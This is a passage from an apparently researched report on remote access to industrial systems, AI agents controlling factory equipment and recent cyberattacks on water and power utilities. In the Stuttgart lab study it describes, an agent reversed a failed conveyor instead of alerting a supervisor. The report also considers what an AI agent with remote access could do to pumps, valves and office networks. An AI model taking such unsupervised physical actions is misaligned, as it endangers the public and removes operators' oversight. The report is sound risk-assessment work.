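North America has about 38% of the exposed hosts in the Censys count. Most of them are in the United States, which has more than 40,000. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, while Asia's rose from 22% to 25%.

Europe's number of hosts seems to have fallen, as well as its share. Multiplying its share by the world total gives roughly 47,000 hosts in 2024 and 43,000 in early 2026, a drop of about 9%. By the same calculation, Asia gained about 5,000 hosts, so both regions changed more than the world total, which stayed nearly flat.

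France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of Europe's decline. Censys suggests that new cybersecurity requirements such as NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, may have contributed, but cautions that its data do not establish a cause. That caution is reasonable, because NIS2 applies across the EU, yet three countries produced most of the change. In Bitsight's 2025 data, Belgium's exposure fell on most protocols, which Umbelino considers consistent with a deliberate clean-up, while Portugal's rose on several. This pattern could arise because some governments enforce the directive faster than others, or because a few large internet providers changed how they handle incoming connections.

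Measurement may also explain part of the shift. Umbelino notes that better scanning, new decoys or a local supplier's commercial success can change a country's count. Rodda and Mavroudis warn that a device's apparent location can be wrong because owners sometimes route connections through a private network or a cloud provider in another country. A control system in Spain that connects through a German data centre may therefore be recorded as being in Germany.

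### What the surveys cannot measure

Nobody knows what proportion of the world's industrial systems is exposed, because nobody knows how many there are. Umbelino observes that large organisations struggle to keep a complete inventory of their own equipment, and that an inventory for an entire country would be even harder. To compare countries, he divided each one's number of exposed addresses by its industrial energy use. This changed the ranking dramatically, but he acknowledges that energy use is a rough substitute for a count of machines. An aluminium smelter uses far more energy than a food factory, which may have just as many controllers.

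The surveys also show little about what the equipment does. A reply in a common protocol may come from a city's water pumps or from a hotel's air conditioning. In the April 2024 data, about a quarter of the apparently real hosts used one of two protocols designed mainly for building automation. The proportion may be higher in the United States, where Censys' *Research Report* (2024) classed more than half of some 40,000 exposed devices as building automation. The total of 134,000 hosts is therefore not a count of power stations and waterworks, although some building controls also matter, since losing the heating in a hospital could be serious.

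A reply to a scan also doesn't establish that an outsider could change anything. A researcher could find out only by sending a command to equipment that belongs to someone else and may be running a live process. Responsible surveys stop after the initial exchange, so the number of exposed hosts that would accept commands from an outsider, whether a person or an AI agent, is unknown.

The count also omits devices on IPv6, the newer and vastly larger address system. Mladenov and colleagues could not include them because no scanner can try every possible IPv6 address and Censys had only recently begun to cover the system. The largest omission is probably equipment reachable only through private networks or suppliers' clouds, such as a wind turbine operated from its manufacturer's control room.

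## Industry that is run remotely by design

Wind farms, pumping stations and solar parks often have nobody on site, so their owners set them up to be operated remotely. Surveys of the internet miss most of these connections, which run over private networks or through suppliers' cloud services. Those who can send commands include the owner's staff, manufacturers, maintenance contractors and companies that manage thousands of small devices at once.

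### Who can send commands, and why owners let them

A central control room lets a few people run many unstaffed sites, as at the Albuquerque water utility. Large solar parks work similarly. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, describes parks in remote areas where engineers log in through a restricted connection and work on a computer inside the plant's network. Grid operators can also send commands to large parks to keep supply and demand in balance.

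Owners often give a machine's manufacturer its own remote connection to the machine. The manufacturer usually knows the machine best, and it can diagnose a fault or install an update without sending anyone. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, lists several forms of this access, including suppliers' web portals, cloud dashboards for maintenance, remote diagnostic tools and temporary sessions for contractors. In its survey, 31% of organisations kept no formal inventory of their remote access points, so the worldwide total can't be counted reliably.

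*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that only 13% of organisations had fully introduced advanced controls on these links, such as recording what remote users do. The true share may be lower, because people who answer a security survey probably work for organisations that take security seriously.

US power companies must now know which suppliers can connect to even their less critical systems, and be able to cut those suppliers off. According to *CIP Low Impact*, a page by the training company HSI, regulators approved this rule in March 2023 and began enforcing it on 1 April 2026. More critical systems already had similar controls.

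With a cloud service, an owner doesn't have to pay for a control room. The equipment sends readings to the supplier's servers, and the owner or a contractor logs in to a web page to see them and, if the service allows it, to change settings. Only 17% of Christopher's respondents reported no cloud use in either their industrial or their office networks. The other 83% could include organisations that only keep office files in the cloud. Even in industrial networks, many cloud services only collect data. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many plants accept commands from the cloud.

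Buildings can also be managed remotely. One system runs the heating, ventilation and lighting in an office block or hospital, and a landlord with many buildings can have a single team or contractor adjust the systems in all of them. The landlord saves energy and avoids sending a technician to every complaint about a cold office. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these buildings either.

### The manufacturer's place in home solar

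A household with solar panels often has less control over them than the company that made the inverter, the device that converts the panels' direct current into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The inverter connects to the manufacturer's cloud through the home's router or a SIM card. The household uses an app, the installer uses a web portal, and other companies use an API that the manufacturer provides. All of these go through the manufacturer's cloud, so the manufacturer decides how much each party can do.

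SolarPower Europe sets out who typically has remote access, though individual sites differ:

| Party | Homes and businesses, up to 1,000 kW | Larger plants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Usually only the functions in the app | Yes, often just to view data |
| Inverter manufacturer | Yes | Usually no direct access once the plant is running |
| Installer | Generally its own installations | No access once the plant is running |
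| Company that pools many systems | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator | Usually no direct access | Yes |
| Other services, such as smart-home apps | Yes | Generally no direct access |

Connecting an inverter to the internet lets a household watch its output on a phone, and the installer can often fix a fault without a visit. Some manufacturers also limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline. DNV assumed that 70% of small systems are connected to the internet but thought the real figure was above 90%.

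Professional operators of large plants usually put their own control system between the manufacturer and the equipment. They still rely on the manufacturer for firmware, the software built into the inverter. Even if the manufacturer can't send direct commands, it can use an update to change how the inverter behaves from then on. SolarPower Europe therefore wants limits on remote control to cover updates as well.

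Governments are also making remote control compulsory for some owners. A recent German law requires solar installations as small as 100 kW to be remotely controllable, so that grid operators can reduce output when there is too much power. SolarPower Europe expects other countries to follow over the coming decades as solar becomes a main source of electricity.

### One account, many sites

A home battery is too small to affect a national grid, but thousands discharging together can supply as much power as a power station. Aggregators are companies that sign up owners of batteries, car chargers and heat pumps and control the devices from one platform, often called a virtual power plant. The owners get cheaper electricity or a payment for letting the company choose when their devices run.

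DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's energy department, reports that British households and businesses could shift about 2.5 GW of demand in 2023 and that the government wants 10 to 12 GW by 2030. (One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Shifting demand away from busy hours lowers bills and reduces the need to build new infrastructure. Customers can set preferences and override the controls, so a driver who needs the car tonight can tell the charger to start now.

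Pooling lets one login control many more devices. A person or AI agent using a householder's account might switch off one charger, whereas one using an operator's account at the aggregator might switch off every charger on the platform. The aggregator can limit this by splitting its devices among several accounts or capping how much any one command can change, but its business depends on being able to adjust many devices together.

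The British government plans to regulate any company that can control 300 MW or more, the level at which it thinks a compromised company could affect a grid already under strain. DESNZ gives the example of a business with 6,000 public chargers rated at 50 kW each, which would be exactly at the threshold. It estimates that 8 to 22 organisations would qualify in the first year, with a central estimate of 11. These estimates come from a 2023 market analysis and may already be low, since the UK had more than 88,500 public chargers in February 2026, almost 20% more than a year earlier.

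The threshold uses the maximum rated capacity of every device a company can control. The load it can actually switch off is usually smaller, because most chargers aren't charging a car at any given moment. DESNZ acknowledges this but prefers rated capacity because it gives every company the same simple calculation.

### How much solar power do manufacturers control?

Estimates for solar manufacturers are much larger and less certain. DNV started with the about 350 GW of inverters shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023 and assumed each manufacturer could control or update 70% of what it had shipped. On that basis, seven manufacturers could each control or update more than 10 GW of European capacity, and 13 could each control or update more than 5 GW.

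The 70% figure is cautious for homes, but applying it to all shipments probably overstates direct control. The shipments include inverters for large plants, to which DNV says manufacturers have little direct access. The 350 GW of inverters shipped is also well above the roughly 269 GW of solar panels the EU had in 2023. Part of the gap arises because the shipments cover all of Europe, but some inverters were probably still in warehouses or had replaced older ones. DNV also assumed that anyone with remote access could change settings and install software, although many manufacturers restrict this.

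Political debate often uses a higher number. Groothuis (2025), a member of the European Parliament, put the capacity that six Chinese suppliers control at over 219 GW in a question to the European Commission, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*. The six largest Chinese manufacturers in DNV's data shipped a combined 219 GW, so the figure seems to count every inverter they sold, including those that are offline or behind a professional operator's controls.

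Global figures are vaguer still. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) puts installed solar capacity at almost 3,000 GW, all of which depends on inverters, but doesn't estimate how much of it any company can control. The German broadcaster DW reports that one Chinese supplier advertised a cloud service monitoring 195 GW in 190 countries, nearly a tenth of the solar capacity then installed. That is the supplier's own claim, and being able to monitor a system doesn't necessarily mean being able to control it.

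Despite these problems, the basic finding that single companies can remotely access gigawatts of capacity seems sound. Even if DNV's method overstated direct control fivefold, the seven largest manufacturers in its analysis would each still have more than 2 GW. It is harder to establish how misuse on that scale would affect the grid. DNV's simulations suggested that the European grid is quite resilient to sudden losses of generation, but that large-scale manipulation could cause serious disturbances. DNV withheld the detailed results from the public version.

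### Rules that miss the rooftops

In spring 2026, the European Commission restricted EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from countries it considers high-risk. China is the only major supplier among them, with about 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity. *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, a Reuters analysis by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, reported that the restrictions could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity.

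The IEA expects the restriction to apply directly only to large projects that receive EU money. It would not cover most rooftop systems, although manufacturers usually have far more direct access to these than to large plants. Cost may be one reason for leaving them out. The IEA estimates that avoiding high-risk suppliers adds just under 2% to the cost of a large project, but around 20% to that of a small system with the more expensive types of inverter. For the simpler inverters common on rooftops, the increase is only 3 to 4%, which makes the exemption harder to justify on cost alone.

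Lithuania regulates remote access instead of funding. It has banned Chinese companies from remotely accessing the management systems of solar, wind and storage facilities, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The rules took effect in May 2025 and have covered existing installations since May 2026, so some owners have had to refit their equipment. Unlike a funding ban, the rules deal with inverters that are already in place. They don't reduce pooling, however, because another company may take over the same remote maintenance.

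Britain's planned rules have a different gap. They cover load controllers, the companies that actively shift demand to help the grid, but not a manufacturer that only sends firmware updates. The government does expect load controllers to manage the risks from their suppliers. It expects the law to come into force around autumn 2027, and companies would have until the end of 2029 to meet the full security standard.

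### AI that advises, adjusts or commands

Much of the AI in industry is only advisory. It might predict that a bearing will fail next month, and an operator then decides whether to stop the machine. A wrong prediction does no damage unless somebody acts on it.

Other software changes settings itself, within limits that people choose. A charging service may start and stop a car's charger as electricity prices change, provided the battery is full by seven in the morning. The program can charge the car at a bad time, but it can't take on a different task. Many such programs use fixed rules or narrow predictive models rather than language models.

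An agent built on a language model can call any of its tools, in an order that nobody worked out beforehand. This is useful when something unexpected happens, because a conventional control program can only deal with faults that an engineer anticipated. This flexibility also makes the agent's behaviour harder to check in advance. In a plant, the agent's tools and the machines' own protections limit what it can do.

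### Agents in a simulated factory

Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich have tested this kind of control in a software simulation of a small demonstration factory that assembles wooden blocks on plates (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*). Six machines around a conveyor belt supply plates, insert blocks, inspect the result, and deliver it or take it apart.

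Each machine offers its functions through OPC UA, a standard interface for industrial equipment, and an MCP server presents those functions to an agent as tools. Another program tracks where every plate and block is, and the agent receives this information before choosing each call. The researchers removed any tool that made no physical sense at that moment, so an agent couldn't inspect a plate that wasn't in the inspection machine.

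They compared three ways of organising the work: a single agent running everything, a coordinator directing specialist agents, and specialists that message one another without a coordinator. They ran each arrangement ten times on each of nine tasks. All the agents used a version of Gemma 4, a freely downloadable Google model, that is small enough to run on one workstation.

Six of the tasks were fairly ordinary, such as filling two orders at once or rebuilding a product that had failed inspection. The agents completed 179 of 180 runs of these. The other three tasks contained hidden faults, and the agents completed 67 of 90 runs. In one of these tasks, an assembly machine reported that it had inserted blocks when it had inserted none. Without having been programmed to do so, the agents had to notice that the inspection results contradicted the machine's report, work out which machine was at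 fault and use another.

No arrangement was best for every fault. When all the blocks in one machine were defective, the single agent switched to the other assembly machine in every run, but the coordinator did so in only two of ten. In the failed runs, the coordinator kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. When part of the conveyor failed without reporting it, the coordinator found another route every time, while the single agent succeeded in only four runs and the specialists without a coordinator in five. Overall, the coordinator solved 87% of runs and the other two arrangements 93% each. To choose between them, an engineer would need to know which faults to expect, which is difficult because the main reason to use agents is to handle unexpected faults.

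The agents moved only simulated blocks. Köhle and colleagues note that physical equipment would add noisy sensors and communication delays, and that nobody knows how well the design would work in a larger factory. A stuck agent in the simulation wasted time and computing power, but one at a chemical plant could cause much more harm. However, the agents could in principle control real machines with little change to the software, because they would use the same interface. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which language models operated real machines, including one on a shop floor.

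They propose a more cautious alternative, in which the agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and a human engineer approves it before any machine runs it. The agents would be less able to respond to faults as they happen, but people could check the program.

### Agents connected to laboratory equipment

Agents have controlled physical equipment at the University of Stuttgart. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes agents that work through a digital twin, a software model that mirrors a machine's current state and offers functions for operating it. The agent reads the state as text and chooses a function, and the twin passes the command to the equipment.

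In one test, people gave a system of AI agents 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of the agents' plans ran successfully on a laboratory production line and achieved their goal. The results first appeared in a 2023 paper, so current models would probably do better.

Another test compared agents' commands with correct answers in 100 situations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, chose correctly in all the routine situations but in only 41% of the exceptional ones, such as missing parts or broken sensors. In one example, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the agent reversed it to clear a possible jam instead of alerting a supervisor, which was the correct response. A person might have tried the same thing, and it might have worked, but the agent could not determine whether it was safe.

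After extra training on examples of events and correct commands, GPT-4o answered all 100 correctly. Three of the other four models reached at least 95%, and the fourth scored 45%. These scores may not carry over to a working plant. Xia warns that this kind of training is suitable only when engineers can describe the range of situations the agent will meet, and they can't list every way a plant might go wrong. People supervised the experiments throughout, and Xia recommends treating such systems as assistants whose decisions a person can review and override.

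Both designs need equipment that describes its functions and current state in a form software can read, which many older plants lack. Xia also finds that conventional controllers remain more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive work, so agents may add little to the control of most individual pumps and valves. They seem more likely to be used to decide what a group of machines should do. Companies that pool energy devices may need less preparation than factories, because their software already sends commands to thousands of devices.

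Neither study measured how far companies have taken adoption on their own. The US government expects adoption to continue and is building ways to test the technology. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models and agents in power systems and other industrial settings. Users can change one element at a time, such as an agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a task steadily harder until the agent fails. A utility could use Stormbreaker to find where an agent becomes unreliable before giving the agent access to live equipment.

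## What attacks on industrial systems have done

Past attacks are the best evidence of how much harm someone can do with remote access to industrial equipment, because attackers send commands to the equipment they reach. Researchers who scan the internet for such equipment don't, so they can't tell how much of it an outsider could operate. People directed the best-known attacks, but an AI agent with the same access would operate the same pumps and valves and face the same physical limits.

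### A hundred exposed water systems in one month

In late July 2026, attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet at water and wastewater utilities across the United States and locked the operators out. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint announcement by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By early August, utilities in at least 12 states had done so, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026).

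The physical effects reported to the FBI included loss of pressure and flooding. The FBI did not say where the flooding happened or how bad it was. When pipes lose pressure, untreated groundwater can seep in, so utilities tell customers to boil their water until tests come back clean. In a bulletin the same day, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods in which staff ran equipment by hand. Officials found no evidence that any drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (2026), a summary of NBC's reporting by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

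In late August, CISA gave the first national total, saying that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector during July and that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). SecureWorld describes the attacks as mostly attempts to look around and gain access, which seems too mild because attackers shut down one town's well and treatment plant. CISA's wording is easier to defend if "significant" means harm to people's health or an outage lasting days.

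The total is also less precise than it appears in headlines. An exposed system may be only part of a utility, and the city of Plymouth, Minnesota, alone had trouble at 16 sites. A targeted system may also keep working. Stengle and Tucker (2026) explain in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that Minnesota officials used "impacted" to mean that investigators had confirmed malicious activity in a water system's technology, whether or not customers noticed anything.

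The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the attackers reached well under 1% of them. But Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall another time when attackers had disrupted operations at so many targets at once. He said he also knew of victims outside the water sector (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

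One of the clearer effects on customers was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where the water authority serves more than 250,000 people. A pump station there failed at around 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m., and the authority lifted its boil-water advisory the next day, according to News From The States. At least a week later, the authority announced that unauthorised cyber activity might have "caused or contributed to" the failure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026) describes a link to Iran as possible.

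Pump stations also fail without being attacked. Earlier that month, an internal power failure at a City of Atlanta pump station also caused low pressure and a boil-water advisory, according to the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management's *Boil Water Advisory Still In Effect* (2026). Utilities have routines for such failures, and these work just as well when the cause is an attack. But attacks are harder to recognise because a pump that stops is more likely to have an ordinary fault.

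### What happened in Minnesota

Minnesota had the largest known group of victims, with more than 30 municipal water systems. Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, was the only one reported to have asked residents to use less water.

On the morning of Monday 27 July, an operator in Braham noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well wasn't working. The equipment had power but no working controls. The mayor, Nate George, said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) that attackers had got into the control system and "just turn[ed] the well off, basically". The treatment plant had also stopped, so the city had only the water already in its tower.

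City staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. Residents kept their water throughout. The tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), much longer than the repair took. The request to save water was a reasonable precaution, because at first nobody knew what was wrong or how long the repair would take.

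The effect on the staff lasted much longer. A week later the city was still keeping the plant off the internet and running it by hand. Someone had to be in the building to adjust the treatment, and the public works department has only two people. George said that hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain the budget, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

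Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, noticed its attack sooner. At about 12:30 a.m. on the Monday, 14 lift stations, which pump sewage towards the treatment works, went offline. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. The city disconnected the affected equipment from outside networks and sent crews to check the sites and run them by hand. Plymouth restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, and water levels and quality had not changed, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026).

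Michael Thompson, the city's public works director, said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that if the lift stations had stopped pumping for long enough, the sewers would have filled and wastewater could have backed up into basements. The city's systems were working again by the time of that report, but it was still making extra manual checks.

South St. Paul said its staff had to run the drinking water system by hand after losing some automated functions. Maple Plain said it lost some automatic controls, and it declared a local emergency on 27 July to speed up its response. It ended the emergency two days later (City of Maple Plain, 2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, but an official said all of them were operating "safely" (Scripps News, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

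The outcome depended heavily on what the affected controller did. In Braham the attackers stopped equipment that supplied the town, whereas Plymouth mainly lost contact with equipment that its crews could still run. Across its cases, the FBI likewise found that the damage depended partly on whether a controller operated machinery or only monitored it, and partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary by Nikita Shah for the think tank CSIS, credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. That fits the accounts from Minnesota, but the FBI's reports of flooding suggest that at least one utility elsewhere did not avoid such effects.

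### Federal warnings before and after

Federal agencies had already warned of similar attacks. On 7 April 2026 the EPA (2026), the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) described an "urgent and ongoing" threat from attackers affiliated with Iran, with which the United States was at war. Organisations in several sectors had already reported disruption to industrial equipment, and some had lost money. The agencies updated the warning on 22 July, four days before the first reports from Minnesota.

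US intelligence agencies then assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FBI did not publicly name a culprit. On 12 August McLaughlin reported that no one had claimed responsibility. But CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed the attacks. The claim may have come after McLaughlin's report, and CSIS notes that Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done.

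CSIS thinks the attackers attacked whatever was easy to reach and wanted mainly to frighten people. If so, the mild effects reflect the attackers' aims and methods as well as the utilities' defences. Someone who wanted to do lasting damage might choose different targets and prepare for longer.

On 19 August the NSA (2026) and other agencies reported that unidentified attackers were probing industrial controllers in the United States with software written with the help of AI. The targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food production and commercial buildings. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce such software. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause physical effects later.

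The activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to another summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The agencies say AI helped people write software, which is far short of an agent choosing a plant and operating it but could still increase the number of attacks. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that attackers used to need expertise and now mostly need time. He has a commercial interest in the threat, but his reasoning is sound. Small utilities may have escaped attention partly because few people with the right skills considered them worth the effort, and attacks that required less expertise would make them more attractive targets.

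Some of those affected could have been in danger even without AI. Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the software company AvePoint, told SecureWorld that AI makes the problem more urgent but that the weaknesses were already there. The July attacks support this, because they stopped a town's well using methods that CSIS describes as basic.

### Earlier attacks on power, fuel and water

The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 had more severe effects than the US water attacks. Attackers reached the control systems of three regional electricity companies and disconnected dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. Staff limited the outage by driving to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. In a 2016 analysis, the SANS Institute and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre reported that the companies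 were still running with reduced automation months later, because the attackers had also damaged the equipment used for remote control. The 2015 attack was the first in what McLaughlin describes as a series of Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid. Another attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals reached the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. There is no public evidence that they reached the systems controlling the pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and filling stations in several south-eastern states ran dry. Because the controls were undamaged, Colonial could restart the pipeline once it was confident that they were safe to use, which took five days.

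Colonial's shutdown was among the most disruptive of these incidents, though the attackers apparently never tampered with a pump or valve. Owners sometimes have to stop equipment because they can't be sure who controls it. An AI agent might cause a similar shutdown by behaving strangely on an office network that an industrial company relies on, even if it had no access to the plant.

In April 2025, attackers took control of a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, western Norway. They opened it fully, releasing about 500 litres of extra water a second for about four hours before anyone noticed. This caused no damage because the valve could release only a small fraction of the water the riverbed below could carry. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

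The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 reached far more sites but had almost no effect on the public. According to CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost their remote connections to the grid operator but kept generating electricity. Security software at the heating plant blocked an attempt to destroy data, and customers did not lose heat.

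CERT Polska compared the attack to arson, since the attackers' only apparent aim was destruction, and they chose a period of freezing weather. It judged that the grid would have remained stable even if all the affected farms had stopped generating. These farms supplied only a small part of Poland's power, so an attack on a company with access to many gigawatts of solar capacity could have a different result.

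### The intrusion in Oldsmar that may not have happened

One of the best-known examples of an attack on a water system comes from Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had reached the treatment plant's controls and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide to about 100 times its normal level. Small amounts of this caustic chemical are used to make water less acidic. An operator saw the change on the screen and reversed it immediately. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks at the plant would have caught the problem.

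Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager said that there had probably been no intruder and that an employee had most likely made a mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Oldsmar is therefore not a confirmed attack, although it is also unproven that the employee was responsible.

In both accounts, someone at a keyboard could request a dangerous dose, and an attentive operator cancelled it before it affected the water. The main lesson about safeguards therefore doesn't depend on who changed the setting. Doubt about who did so does weaken the evidence about attackers, because Oldsmar was one of very few reported cases in the United States in which an intruder seemed to be trying to poison people. CSIS lists an attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water in April 2020, which it attributes to Iran.

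### Short outages and long repairs

In March 2026, ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays, reached a server at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Staff unplugged the server and ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours, according to DysruptionHub (2026). The water remained safe, and the attack had no effect on the public.

Minot's customers noticed nothing, but its staff lost most of a day to manual work. Other attacks also affected operators for longer than they affected the public:

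| Attack | Effect on the public | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for 1 to 6 hours | Reduced automation for months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages in several states | Pipeline shut for 5 days |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | None | Valve fully open for about 4 hours |
| Poland, 2025 | None | Lost remote connections to more than 30 wind and solar farms |
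| Minot, March 2026 | None | Manual operation for about 16 hours |
| Clayton County, July 2026 (possible attack) | Low pressure or no water for about 3 hours; boil-water advisory until the next day | Pump station failure |
| Braham, July 2026 | Request to save water | Plant restarted in 90 minutes; manual operation for at least a week |
| Plymouth, July 2026 | None | Manual operation until communications returned the next day |

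Apart from the Colonial Pipeline attack, most effects on the public were local and lasted hours. One reason is that water and power companies routinely deal with storms, broken pipes and equipment failures. Water companies keep water in towers, and both kinds of company have staff who know the equipment and can go to the site.

Manual operation helped in Ukraine, Minot, Braham and Plymouth. Ukrainian staff used it to restore service after it had failed, while Plymouth's crews used it to prevent any interruption. Manual operation works only if the machinery is intact and still has manual controls, and enough trained people can reach it. It is much less certain how long a department of two people could keep a plant running this way.

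Attacks on many places at once would make this harder. Plymouth assigned extra staff to watch its system, and several Minnesota cities needed help from state and federal agencies in the same week. A small city might normally borrow engineers from a neighbour or call its equipment contractor, but neither would be much help if the neighbour was also running its plant by hand and the contractor had 30 other customers in trouble. In July the sites recovered quickly enough that any shortage of help did little harm. A wave of attacks that stopped more equipment could do more harm, even if no single attack was more sophisticated.

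### One supplier, many customers

America's water system seems hard to disrupt on a national scale because it consists of so many separate utilities. John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told SecureWorld that a successful attack on a single small utility doesn't become a broad public threat because water infrastructure is spread out and varied.

That is true of any one attack, but separate utilities may have very similar equipment. They often buy controllers from the same manufacturers and hire the same contractors to install them. The FBI noticed that several victims in July had similar network arrangements supplied by outside companies, which may have let attackers reuse a successful attack on those companies' other customers. At least one organisation found that someone had changed the controllers' programs at several of its sites.

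A security problem at one supplier can involve many customers. In a separate incident in August, Micro-Comm, which supplies the water sector, suffered a data breach and advised its customers to change their passwords as a precaution. The FBI told the company that the attack was opportunistic and had not specifically targeted it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* mentions the breach alongside CISA's total, but neither article establishes that the breach played any part in the July attacks.

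Shared technology also connects different sectors. McLaughlin notes that operators of critical infrastructure tend to rely on the same technology, and consistent with this, Lee knew of victims outside the water sector. The number of separate owners is therefore a poor measure of how well an industry can resist a large attack. The number of utilities that depend on the same installer, remote connection or controller would be a better measure, but there seems to be no public count.

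### Attacks that nobody hears about

Only four of the roughly 30 Minnesota systems first reported as affected had been publicly identified by 29 July. A spokesperson for the state's IT agency said the others were classified as "nonpublic", according to WNOV (2026), a Milwaukee radio station. There are reasonable security grounds for withholding the names, but outsiders can't check what happened in those places or how long repairs took.

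Other disclosures came late. Minot's city manager told the council about the March ransomware incident in a letter dated the 31st, more than two weeks later. Clayton County first announced a pump failure and only later a possible attack. Such an incident may stay in the records as an equipment fault unless an official investigates and publishes the result.

Missing reports could make attacks look more or less harmful than they are. Failed and trivial attacks are easy to overlook, and counting them would make the average attack look even milder. A company might also hide a serious incident because it fears lawsuits or losing customers. A blackout affecting 225,000 people is harder to hide than damage inside a private factory, so the public record is probably most complete for services that many households use.

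Some attackers also have reasons to wait. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that they say has hidden inside American infrastructure to prepare for a possible conflict. Such an intruder causes no outage and may leave no visible sign, so counts of past disruptions can't measure what it could do if it acted.

The small number of severe cases is an even bigger problem for estimating the risk. Suppose each attack on a water system had a 3% chance of causing a disaster. If the attacks were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance that 100 of them would pass without a disaster (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.048). At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record over 100 attacks would therefore only rule out a risk above about 3% per attack, and a 3% risk is far too high for a water supply.

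Even that calculation overstates how much the July figures show. The attacks happened close together, involved similar equipment and may have been carried out by one group, so they are much less informative than 100 independent attempts. They are a fairly good guide to what happens when attackers quickly lock small utilities out of their own controllers, but a much weaker guide to attackers who spend months studying one plant. Stuxnet and Triton, which targeted more heavily protected sites, show that such attackers exist.

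## Freight, ports, warehouses and vehicles

The attackers in Minnesota had to reach the equipment that runs a town's well in order to stop it. Freight can be easier to stop, because a container moves only after several companies have exchanged the right messages about it. A single missing message can delay the container for days, even if the container is undamaged and the crane is working.

### One container from Shanghai to California

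Suppose a shop in California orders a container of chairs from a factory near Shanghai. At almost every step a computer can request what happens next, though people still do much of the physical work:

| Step | What software can request | What usually needs a person on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Space on a ship at a quoted rate | Nothing |
| Collection from the factory | An empty container and a truck | Packing the chairs, sealing the doors, driving |
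| Export filings | Shipping instructions, the container's weight, customs details | Weighing; any customs inspection |
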